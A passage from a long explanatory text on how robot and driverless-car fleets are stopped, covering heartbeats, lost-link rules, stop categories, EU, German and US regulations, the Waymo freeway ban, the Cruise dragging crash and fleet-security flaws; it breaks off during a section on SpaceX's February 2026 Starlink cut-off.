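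### How many robots miss the command

If each of 500 robots receives a single command with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them receive it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A link that seems very reliable for one robot will therefore almost certainly fail for at least one robot in a large fleet.

Repeating the command helps a lot if the attempts fail independently. With a failure probability q for each attempt, a robot misses all k attempts with probability qᵏ, and the chance that all N robots receive at least one is:

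(1 − qᵏ)ᴺ

| Attempts | Robots missed, on average | Chance that all 500 receive the command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 99.95% |

But attempts within the same second are rarely independent. A robot behind a steel rack is likely to miss the third message for the same reason it missed the first. Suppose nine out of ten failures are momentary and one comes from a dead spot. Then about one robot in 1,000 misses every attempt, and the chance of reaching all 500 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, no matter how often the server tries.

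Jamming is the extreme case. If 25 of the 500 robots are in a jammed area, three attempts to send the stop command will very probably reach the other 475 but none of the 25. The operator could accurately report that 95% of the fleet had stopped while the robots still moving were all in one area, perhaps the one where stopping them matters most.

Spacing out attempts to send the stop command allows time for a temporary loss of signal to end, but a car moving at 15 metres a second covers 450 metres in the 30 seconds between attempts. Sending the command over two different networks is usually better, because a dead spot is less likely to affect both.

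The server also has to keep the order in force after sending it. Otherwise, a robot that was charging with its radio off could turn on and start working during the emergency.

### Passing the command from robot to robot

Robots can also relay a stop command to each other. In the standard model of random spreading, every robot that has the command passes it to one other robot, picked at random, in each round. Pittel (1987), in *On Spreading a Rumor*, proved that the number of rounds needed to reach all n members of a group is close to:

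log₂ n + ln n

For 500 robots, this is 9.0 + 6.2, or about 15 rounds.

At first, almost every message reaches a robot that doesn't have the command yet, so the number of robots with it roughly doubles each round. Nine doublings would be enough for 512 robots. Later, most messages go to robots that already have the command. Each round, a robot without it then has about a 37% chance of not being picked, so the number without it falls by nearly two-thirds. Reaching the last few takes about six more rounds.

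At ten rounds a second, the command would reach the whole fleet in 1.5 seconds. Real robots can often signal only their neighbours, so the command spreads more slowly. If 500 robots stand in a grid of 20 by 25 and each passes the command to the robots directly beside it, a command that starts in one corner needs 19 + 24 = 43 rounds, or about four seconds, to reach the opposite corner.

A relayed command can sometimes reach robots in a jammed area, because a neighbour's signal is much stronger than a distant operator's. But it can't cross a split in the network. Suppose jamming separates 100 drones from the other 400, so that neither group can hear the other. A command that starts among the 400 will never reach the 100, however many rounds the robots relay it. The formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that any robot can contact any other.

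The 100 drones can still exchange messages with each other, so they may continue the mission as a coordinated group. A drone that flew between the two groups could carry the command, but an operator can't rely on this. Relaying also spreads a forged command as quickly as a real one, so each robot has to check that a command is genuine before acting on it or passing it on.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a regular message that lets a robot keep operating. If no heartbeat arrives in time, the robot stops. This works for the 25 robots in the jammed area and for the 100 drones, because they can all stop without receiving a message.

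For example, a server might send a heartbeat to each robot every half second. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the robot, and if the timer reaches its two-second limit, the robot begins to stop. To halt the whole fleet, an operator can switch off the heartbeats, and every robot that follows the rule will begin to stop within two seconds.

The time limit should run from when the server sends the heartbeat. A congested network can deliver messages late, so a robot that counted from their arrival might keep moving on permission that was ten seconds old. Engineers can prevent this by giving each heartbeat an expiry time, as long as the robot's clock agrees with the server's. The timer should also run separately from the main driving program, so that a crash in that program doesn't stop the timer.

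Robot arms that run from a remote processor stop soon after they lose the connection, even if nobody designed them to, because they use up their stored movements. A drone with its whole route in memory can keep flying, so it needs a heartbeat, a regular signal whose loss triggers a shutdown.

### Choosing the time limit

A car moving at 15 metres a second travels 30 metres after the last heartbeat before it begins to brake if the limit is 2 seconds, and 450 metres if the limit is 30 seconds. The braking distance adds to these figures.

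Mobile connections often drop for a few seconds, and a short limit could stop cars during these gaps, even though it seems safer. The table shows the effect on a fleet of 500 cars. The gap rates are assumptions, and real rates would depend on the city and the network.

| Time limit | Distance before the car begins to stop | Longer gaps per car per hour (assumed) | Needless stops per hour in the fleet |
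|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 30 m | 1 | 500 |
| 10 seconds | 150 m | 0.1 | 50 |
| 30 seconds | 450 m | 0.02 | 10 |
| 2 minutes | 1,800 m | 0.002 | 1 |

Needless stops can cause injuries, because other drivers may run into a car that stops for no visible reason. If the fleet drives ten hours a day, the 2-second limit causes about 1.8 million needless stops a year. If one in 100,000 leads to a crash, that is about 18 crashes a year. The 30-second limit causes 36,500 needless stops a year and, at the same rate, a crash about every three years. To justify the shorter limit, the company would have to expect that stopping cars 28 seconds sooner in emergencies would prevent more harm than the extra crashes would cause.

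The best limit therefore depends on the kind of fleet. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers only 3 metres in two seconds, it usually has good Wi-Fi, and a needless stop causes little more than a delay. A short limit makes sense there but could be dangerous on a motorway.

The averages in the table also don't show signal gaps that affect many cars at once. If a mobile network fails for 40 seconds across a city, all 500 cars lose their heartbeats together, and under a 30-second limit they all begin to stop at about the same time. Something like this may have happened in Wuhan. A heartbeat protects people from robots that nobody can reach, but it also means that a network fault can stop the whole fleet.

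Designers can reduce the trade-off by making the response gradual. Suppose a car begins to slow after two seconds without a heartbeat, braking gently from 15 to 5 metres a second, and starts to pull over only after 30 seconds. It covers about 195 metres in those 30 seconds, instead of the 450 it would cover at its original speed. If the link returns after five seconds, the car has only slowed briefly. A second network also helps, because the car can accept a heartbeat from either one and needs to stop only if both fail.

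### When the server keeps sending permission

A heartbeat shows that something is still sending permission, but not that the robot ought to have it. If a faulty server sends cars into a closed road while its heartbeats continue, the loss-of-signal stop won't trigger. An intruder who has captured the server can keep the heartbeats going and block any stop command that passes through it.

The program that sends heartbeats may keep running after the server's planning program has crashed. Engineers can detect this by requiring each heartbeat to contain something only a working planner could supply, such as a reply to the robot's latest position report. This doesn't protect against an intruder who also controls the planner.

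The fleet therefore needs a stop channel that doesn't run through the fleet server. It should have its own transmitter, a different radio link and a receiver on each robot that can trigger a stop without the main software. Someone should be able to use it without depending on the fleet server. A red button on the operator's screen is not a separate channel if it only sends a request to that server.

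Designers then have to decide what a robot does when the separate channel goes silent. If the robot keeps running, an attacker can disable the channel by jamming it. If the robot needs heartbeats from both the server and the separate channel to keep running, jamming either one stops it, but gaps on either link also cause needless stops. With the rates in the table and a 30-second limit, the fleet would have about 20 needless stops an hour instead of 10.

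### What robots do when they lose the link

Under its lost-link rule, a robot that loses its link might stop, land, return, wait or continue, or do several of these in turn. The right choice depends mostly on what is around the robot and whether it can stand still safely.

| Fleet | Typical or possible rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | Stop in place | A stopped robot can block an aisle or an exit |
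| Small civil drones | Hover for a while, then return or land | Returning usually needs satellite navigation, which may fail at the same time |
| Robotaxis | Pull over, or finish the trip first | Nobody outside can intervene while the car looks for a place to stop |
| Unmanned boats | Stop and wait | Wind and current move the boat |
| Attack drones | Continue, return or land | If the drone continues, nobody can call off the attack |

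Continuing after a loss of signal can be reasonable. Under US rules, a pilot who loses radio contact while flying in cloud generally follows the last route that air traffic control assigned. Controllers can then predict where the aircraft will go and keep others out of its way. A drone that returns straight home might surprise people more than one that continues on its planned route, particularly if it climbs first to clear buildings.

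The right response to a lost signal also depends on where the robot is. Stopping is sensible in a warehouse aisle but not on a railway crossing, and a drone over a crowd should not land. Without a signal, the onboard system has to choose a safe place by itself. A robot with very little onboard autonomy may be able only to stop, even where that is dangerous.

Designers of armed drones may prefer them to continue an attack after losing signal, as in Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian bombers, because an enemy could easily defend against drones that turned back at the first jammer. This reverses the usual priorities and is the worst rule for anyone who might need to cancel the attack.

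### What the law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers machines such as warehouse robots but not ordinary road vehicles. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. If that function is not active, the machine "shall not be able to operate". For machines that a person drives by remote control, the regulation also requires an automatic stop "if no validation signal is detected within a specified time". The validation signal is a heartbeat, and the wording leaves the time limit to the manufacturer.

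The supervisor may use these remote actions only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, for example on camera. This condition is sensible for starting a machine, but read literally, it also applies to stopping one. That could cause trouble, because a supervisor who has just lost the video may urgently need to stop the machine.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, has already amended how it interacts with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mainly by changing which law governs AI inside a machine. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that applying both laws to the same machine might have led to overlaps, so the EU moved machinery to a part of the AI Act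 that leaves more to each industry's own rules.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving is more specific about lost links. Each car must have a stable, protected radio link to a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it during operation. If this link breaks off ("wenn diese Funkverbindung abbricht"), the car must put itself into a minimal-risk state, in which it stands still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. A German robotaxi that has lost contact therefore can't finish its trip. The law is less clear about whether a two-second gap counts as a broken link, so the company still has to choose a time limit.

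US rules for small civil drones, known as Part 107, require the pilot to ensure that the drone will pose "no undue hazard to other people, other aircraft, or other property" after a loss of control for any reason. The rules don't prescribe a manoeuvre, so landing, returning or hovering could each comply, depending on the place. One person may normally fly only one drone at a time, so a fleet operator who wants one pilot for many drones needs a waiver. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed separate rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, where a lost link matters more because the pilot can't see where the drone goes.

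The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as issued in January 2023, has the loosest rules on stopping of the four. One clause covers semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. These weapons attack only targets that a person has selected, and "in the event of degraded or lost communications" they must not select and attack new ones by themselves. The clause doesn't require them to land or turn back, so they may still attack a target the operator chose earlier, even if the operator has since changed their mind.

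A different requirement applies to autonomous weapons, which can select their own targets. They must complete an attack within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else end it or seek further input from the operator. Losing contact doesn't by itself require a weapon to stop. But a weapon that can't stay within those limits would have to end the attack if it had no link, because it couldn't get further input.

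The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) requires companies to continuously monitor the status of each driverless car on a public road. A company can't monitor a car that has lost its link, so letting such a car drive on for long would arguably break this rule, although the law doesn't prescribe which manoeuvre the car must make when it loses its link.

### Two minutes to clear an area

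Since 1 July 2026, the same law has let police officers, firefighters and emergency dispatchers order driverless cars out of an area. The official sends the company an "emergency geofencing message", which can identify the area by address, intersection or coordinates. The message must include the order's duration, which the official can extend if necessary.

Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company "shall issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified". The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, so the cars may take longer to leave. Companies had complained that the state's draft rules went further than the law. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accepted the complaint in its *Final Statement of Reasons* and changed its definition to match the law.

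The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the intended result more strictly. Cars inside the area must leave and no others may enter. A company whose cars violate the restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended. The DMV will consider the circumstances, which presumably partly protects a company that sent the order on time but had a car stuck in traffic.

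Two minutes is quick for a process that may begin with a phone call, but a car travelling towards a fire at 10 metres a second covers 1.2 kilometres in that time, so some cars that were well outside the area when the official sent the message could be inside it before they receive the order. Some cars may also miss the first attempt. If 40 cars are in or near the area and each receives the order with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one misses it is about one in three.

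The law doesn't require the company to tell the official when the last car has left, so a stop command can be carried out without confirmation. Firefighters can see a car blocking their own street, but not one about to turn into the next street.

Officials can also stop or move a single car by calling the company's emergency line. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car or have it move as the official directs. Remote assistants must also be able to bring a car to a controlled stop, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that California has since added fines for when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes.

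An area order suits central control because one message can cover many cars while the rest of the fleet keeps working. A firefighter doesn't have to find each car, and a car several streets away can turn round before anyone at the scene sees it. However, this depends on the company's staff, its server and the mobile network, any of which may be disrupted during the same emergency.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

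In November 2026, Waymo used the same kind of central control on a much larger scale. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

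On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesperson said the cars' repeated entry into active construction zones made Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo took its cars off freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and then in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. The service continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

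The DMV could be this selective because it had new powers. Under its 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It therefore had to arrange a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, when it wanted fewer cars on the road after a series of incidents in 2023. Since April 2026, it has been able to restrict a company by area, type of road, weather, hours or number of cars. It can still revoke a permit over an imminent hazard, as the law blog Inside Global Tech notes, but in this case it did not restrict Waymo's street service.

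Central control works well for this kind of withdrawal. Cars on a freeway can take the next exit while the server plans every new trip on ordinary streets, so no car needs to stop in a traffic lane. A missed message also does less harm than in an emergency stop, because if the server assigns each route, a car that misses the first notice still shouldn't receive another freeway trip. The company can reverse the decision for every car at once.

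Limits stored on each car can back up the central decision. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that its cars are "incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" outside their approved area. If the stored limits exclude freeways, a car should refuse a freeway route even if a faulty server sends one. The company still has to deliver the new limits to each car, but after that the limits work without a connection.

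The withdrawal is weaker evidence about emergencies because it doesn't show how quickly Waymo could have cleared the freeways if it had needed to. The DMV issued its order six days after the Route 101 incident, and people spent that time investigating and deciding. The order became public only on 17 November.

Waymo could take its cars off the freeways much more easily than it could teach them to recognise a closure, and an earlier withdrawal had not solved that problem either. The company left the freeways in May because of how its cars behaved in construction zones, a day after it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas over extreme weather (SFist, 2026). In June, it recalled thousands of cars for a software fix. Federal regulators had cited 13 construction-zone cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May (Claims Journal, *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After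 Crackdown by California DMV*, 2026). Waymo returned to the freeways in late July, and little more than three months later its cars were again driving into closed lanes.

The incident on Interstate 280 also shows that central control can be too slow to stop a car. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down. Even if the officer had called Waymo and someone had answered within the required 30 seconds, a car at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) could have travelled 750 metres before the conversation began.

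## What a robot does when it stops, and stopping it on the spot

When a robot receives a stop command, or its heartbeats end, it still has to carry out the stop. A wheeled warehouse robot can usually lose power where it is, but most other robots have to reach a safe state first.

Stopping a robot badly can be worse than not stopping it. If we ignore air resistance, a drone that loses power 50 metres up while flying at 15 metres a second hits the ground about three seconds later, nearly 50 metres further on, at more than 100 km/h. A controlled descent from that height at two metres a second takes 25 seconds, and the drone needs its motors and sensors the whole way down.

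Switching off the driving software doesn't stop a car either. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to a study that the Assembly Transportation Committee cites, a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. The driving system shut down while the car was moving, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

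### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a manual for the company's robot arms, defines them by what happens to the power:

- Category 0: the machine loses power immediately. This suits a warehouse robot whose brakes are held open by electricity, because springs close them as soon as the power goes.
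- Category 1: the machine brakes under control and then loses power. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, an extract from a manual by the robot maker ABB, gives an example in which the motors brake the robot for about one second before the controller cuts their power.
- Category 2: the machine stops under control and keeps its power. A robot arm might pause like this while holding a part, ready to continue.

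According to *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, stop categories 0 and 1 are acceptable in an emergency but category 2 is not. This is presumably because category 2 leaves the machine powered, so it could move again if its software made a mistake.

A category 1 stop is gentler than a category 0 stop and keeps an arm under control while it slows, but it depends on the motors and their controller for that last second. If the circuit cuts power only once the machine is standing still, a machine that fails to brake never loses power. A timer like ABB's cuts the power whether or not the machine has stopped.

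### Walking robots

None of the three stop categories suits a walking robot well. A category 0 stop can make it fall. If a humanoid 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres a second (25 km/h), and the robot might weigh as much as a person it landed on.

A category 2 stop leaves a legged robot standing. Staying upright takes constant small corrections, 1,000 a second in Figure's Helix 02, so the motors have to stay on even with the person who pressed the button right next to the robot.

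Category 1 is the most promising. The robot takes a step or two to halt, sits or kneels, and only then loses power. This could take several seconds, during which a moving joint might trap someone's hand. It also relies on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. For that case, designers can make the motors short-circuit when they lose power. A short-circuited motor resists turning, so the robot sinks to the floor more slowly.

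Safety standards have lagged behind these machines. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. IEC 60204-1 specifies what happens to the power when a robot stops but not what posture it should end in, so a manufacturer that relies on that standard alone has to choose the safe state.

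Choosing how to stop a robot is much easier inside a fence, where a fall damages only the robot and a plain power cut is good enough. A power cut isn't good enough in a home or a hospital corridor, where the robot could fall on someone.

### The minimal risk condition

When a road vehicle can't continue its trip, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". For example, a car whose camera fails might slow down, pull over to the kerb and switch on its hazard lights.

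Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" is only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be as low as possible, and SAE J3016, which defines the term, excludes safety from its scope. A car stopped in the fast lane, as some were in Wuhan, could arguably qualify.

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require companies to describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee. Companies must also describe the backup that brings a car to a controlled stop if a failure prevents it from reaching that condition. When a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, the company must report how long it stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether it was on railway tracks.

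Stopping suddenly in a lane is itself risky. The committee cites a study in which 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure doesn't show how many followed a needless stop, since human drivers also rear-end each other. But in 2023 federal regulators investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking, and closed the case only after a software recall.

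California also requires reports of hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or higher. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second at a rate of more than 5 metres per second squared. The rule applies only to cars with a testing permit, so the commercial fleets that do most of the driving are exempt.

### What every robot needs on board

A robot may stop because it has lost its link to the server, so even one that takes all its orders from the server must be able to reach its safe state without help. The onboard ability this requires depends mainly on how long the stop lasts. The times below are rough.

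| Robot | Safe state | Time to reach it | What has to work until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Standing still | 1 second | Brakes |
| Robot arm | Still, without power | 1 second | Motors and their controller |
| Walking robot | Sitting or lying | Several seconds | Balance control and battery |
| Drone at 50 metres | On the ground | 25 seconds | Motors, height sensor, a view of the ground, battery |
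| Car in city traffic | Parked out of the traffic | 30 seconds or more | Cameras, steering, brakes and the software to avoid other road users |

The need to stop safely without a server limits how much computing a company can move off the robot. A warehouse robot needs very little onboard computing to stop safely. A car needs most of a driving system, because finding a gap in traffic and pulling over is ordinary driving. If a server handled the car's perception and the link failed, the car could only brake in its lane.

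The server could still help by sending a list of suitable stopping places with every route. The car would store the list and use it if it lost contact, but would have to check for itself whether somebody had already parked in a given place.

### The Cruise crash

In October 2023, a Cruise car tried to pull over to a safe place and dragged a woman along the road. Cruise (2024) published the investigation it commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

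On the evening of 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco at about 35 km/h and threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 30 km/h, and one of its front wheels ran over her. It stopped after 1.8 seconds with her underneath.

That should have been the end of it, but several errors followed:

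1. The car's laser scanners could see only her raised leg just before the impact, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.
2. For a side collision, the programmed response was to stop in the outermost lane. For a frontal one, it would have been an emergency stop.
3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, so the software didn't accept the place where it was standing.
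4. Less than a tenth of a second after halting, the car moved off again. It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h.
5. One rear wheel was turning differently from the others. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car, 8.8 seconds after it had first hit her.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car did what it was designed to do in a side collision. A camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them.

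A person could have prevented the dragging if the car had waited. According to Koopman, remote assistance staff were connected to the car's video within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their approval before moving again. Without the wheel fault, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

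Requiring human approval after every collision with a pedestrian would have disrupted Cruise's service very little. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), in which the US road safety regulator closed its investigation, counts only five such collisions among 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. The rule would have had to cover more than those five, since the car in San Francisco hadn't identified what it hit. Cruise's software treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person when it chose its response, so a car that ran over a traffic cone would also have had to wait for approval, though that still seems a small inconvenience.

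The regulator's recall notice, NHTSA (2023), covered 950 Cruise vehicles. According to the notice, a vehicle that moves after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Cruise told the regulator that the car "would have remained stationary" with the new software. The company has since closed its robotaxi business.

The same car may therefore need opposite rules. It should usually pull over if it loses its link on a busy road, but if it hits something it can't identify, it should stay where it is until a person has looked. Without a link, it should wait until somebody arrives. The onboard software has to tell these situations apart, which Cruise's software failed to do.

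The aftermath also matters to anyone relying on a regulator to halt a fleet. More than 100 Cruise employees knew of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, but nobody mentioned it in the first meetings with regulators. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had meant to let a video show the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly. It found no proof of intent to mislead.

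### Emergency buttons

Someone standing next to a machine can stop it without a network, usually with an emergency button. A well-designed button bypasses the robot's main computer and interrupts the electric current that holds a switch closed between the battery and the motors. The switch then springs open and the motors lose power, even if the computer has crashed or an intruder controls it. A broken wire in the button's circuit also stops the machine, instead of leaving it running without a working button.

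Once pressed, the button should stay down until a person releases it, and releasing it should allow a restart but not cause one.

For a category 1 stop, pressing the button can signal the controller to brake and simultaneously start a separate timer that cuts the power whether or not the controller has braked.

This works less well for cars and drones, because they can't finish stopping if the power is cut partway through. A stop button in a moving car should first make the car pull over. A small, separate emergency program could do this if it ran on its own computer with direct access to the brakes and steering. Once the car has stopped, cutting the power is fine.

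### California's rules for police and firefighters

In California, every driverless vehicle except the heavier trucks must carry a two-way voice device that lets police and firefighters at the roadside reach a remote human operator within 30 seconds, the same limit the state sets for answering emergency calls. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces this law and a new one that will add to it.

If a car has a manual override, which lets someone inside move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to the override in an emergency and train them to use it. They can then immobilise the car or move it out of the way. Companies' plans for emergency responders must also explain how to tell whether a car is driving itself, how to approach it safely and how to disconnect its power. The California DMV requires companies to update these plans every year.

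The access rule applies only to cars that have an override. Trucks of 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more are exempt from both the access rule and the voice device requirement, although the DMV may write separate requirements for them. This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a truck blocking a fire station is harder to push aside than a taxi.

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. When an emergency official asks for a technician, the company must immediately send one who can drive the car away or tow it. If a commercial car has no steering wheel, pedals or manual override, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it as an official directs, or turn it off and keep it stationary, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). If remote staff can't move the car, the company has to send a technician or a tow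 truck.

Cities and counties will be able to sue for up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. If firefighters first spend 15 minutes trying to solve the problem with remote staff, the car could be in their way for 45 minutes before this penalty applies. The court may also consider circumstances beyond the company's control. A separate penalty of up to $5,000 per violation covers failures to send a technician or to warn local authorities about a fleet-wide breakdown.

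In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire close to Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. That is a long time in an emergency, but realistic for moving a car by hand. The account comes from *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a statement from the office of Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill and had an interest in a striking example. The statement also refers to about 1,500 stalled Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not the number of cars.

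Other governments are taking similar steps. Texas announced licensing and emergency response plans in June 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in the US Congress to set national standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

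### China's deactivation override

From July 2027, China's mandatory standard will also require cars to have a way to override and deactivate the automated driving system, and safe procedures for switching it on and off, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Deactivation is simple when a car has a backup driver, because the driver takes the wheel. The system must monitor whether that person is ready. In a robotaxi, nobody may be ready to take over, and a passenger who switched off the driving system at speed would put the car in the same position as the Pony.ai car. A safe deactivation in a car without a driver should therefore stop the car first and hand over control only once it is standing still.

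### The limits of stopping by hand

A stop button on the robot still works when a jammer, a server failure or an intruder has disabled every remote command, but someone has to reach it. Nobody can press a button on a drone in the air or a car moving along a motorway, and walking up to a malfunctioning robot arm may be the most dangerous way to stop it.

Designers also have to decide who can use the button. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no training, key or network. Controls this easy to use will lead to many needless stops. If the controls are behind a locked door, pranksters can't use them, but a police officer may need half an hour to reach them. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone stop a slow or stationary machine but let only trained people restart or move it.

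The number of machines is the biggest limit. If it takes 30 minutes to reach and secure each car, a fleet of 1,000 cars needs 500 hours of work. Fifty technicians would take ten hours if the stuck cars didn't hold them up. In a warehouse, ten workers spending two minutes on each robot would need more than three hours for 1,000 robots.

A warehouse can avoid most of those visits with a wall button that switches off the heartbeats for the whole floor, so that one person can stop every robot from one place. The button still works if the server has crashed, provided it cuts the transmitter's power directly. A city has no equivalent button because its cars receive their heartbeats through a public mobile network, which nobody would want to switch off in an emergency.

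## Who can take over a fleet or switch it off

A wall button that halts every robot in a warehouse works for anyone who presses it, including an intruder or an angry employee. A remote stop command has the same weakness on a larger scale, because anyone who gains access to it may be able to halt robots in every city at once. A channel that carries driving instructions is more dangerous still, because someone who controlled it could do more than block roads by stopping a thousand taxis, and might send them to block hospitals.

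Designers can limit the damage an intruder can do by keeping stop commands and driving instructions on separate channels. If a robot's stop receiver recognises only one message, an intruder who takes over the stop channel can halt the fleet but can't steer it. Onboard autonomy also gives some protection, since a car that can reject a remote assistant's bad advice can reject an intruder's too. An intruder who can send software updates can remove that protection by replacing the program that rejects bad advice.

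### Blocking, forging and misusing a stop

An attacker can interfere with a stop command in several ways, and each needs its own defence:

- Blocking means keeping a genuine stop command from reaching the robots, for example by jamming the radio or disabling the server. Heartbeats are the main defence.
- Forging means sending a fake command that the robots accept as genuine. The defence is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but every robot can check. Each command also needs a number or an expiry time. Otherwise, an attacker could record a genuine stop and send it again a week later.
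- Misusing means giving a genuine command for a bad reason. The person may work for the company or may have stolen a key. A signature doesn't help here, because the robots receive a perfectly valid order. The company can require a second person's approval, limit how many robots one order covers and keep a record of who gave it.

Heartbeats protect against blocking but make needless stops easier to cause, since a jammer can halt the robots without forging anything. A jammer affects only the robots within its range, while a stolen key could stop the whole fleet, so a company that has to choose should probably secure its keys first.

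### Flaws in makers' systems

Many robots stay connected to their maker after the sale, so a flaw in the maker's systems can expose machines that belong to thousands of people. In February 2026, The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a games controller, found that DJI's servers gave him access to about 7,000 of the vacuums in 24 countries. He could control them remotely and watch and listen through their cameras and microphones. DJI fixed the problem that month with two updates, and owners didn't have to do anything.

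IEEE Spectrum reported in September 2025 that the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found a flaw in two models of robot dog and two humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker within radio range could use it to take full control of a robot, which could then infect other Unitree robots nearby. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out.

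An infection like this could spread through a group the way a relayed stop command does, so onboard autonomy doesn't rule out a mass takeover. If the number of infected robots doubled every minute, an attacker could control all 500 robots in a warehouse in about nine minutes, even if none of them took orders from a server.

A company can fix a flaw in its own servers for every customer at once, but a flaw in the robots remains in each one until it receives the update. A robot kept offline is harder to attack from a distance, but it may miss updates and stay vulnerable for years to someone standing next to it.

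### The Starlink cut-off of February 2026

The company that runs a communication link can disable fleets it doesn't own, without hacking anything. SpaceX did this to Russian drones in February 2026. Russian troops had no official access to Starlink and used terminals smuggled in through Central Asia and the Persian Gulf, according to Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink*. In autumn 2025, the Russian drone unit Rubicon began fitting them to cheap drones that hunted vehicles 20 to 80 km behind Ukrainian lines. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) dates the turning point to 26 January, when a drone controlled through Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked SpaceX for help.

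SpaceX couldn't simply switch off coverage near the front, because Ukraine's command system depended on it. Fedorov had warned in 2024 that doing so would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drones. The company needed a way to tell the two sides' terminals apart.

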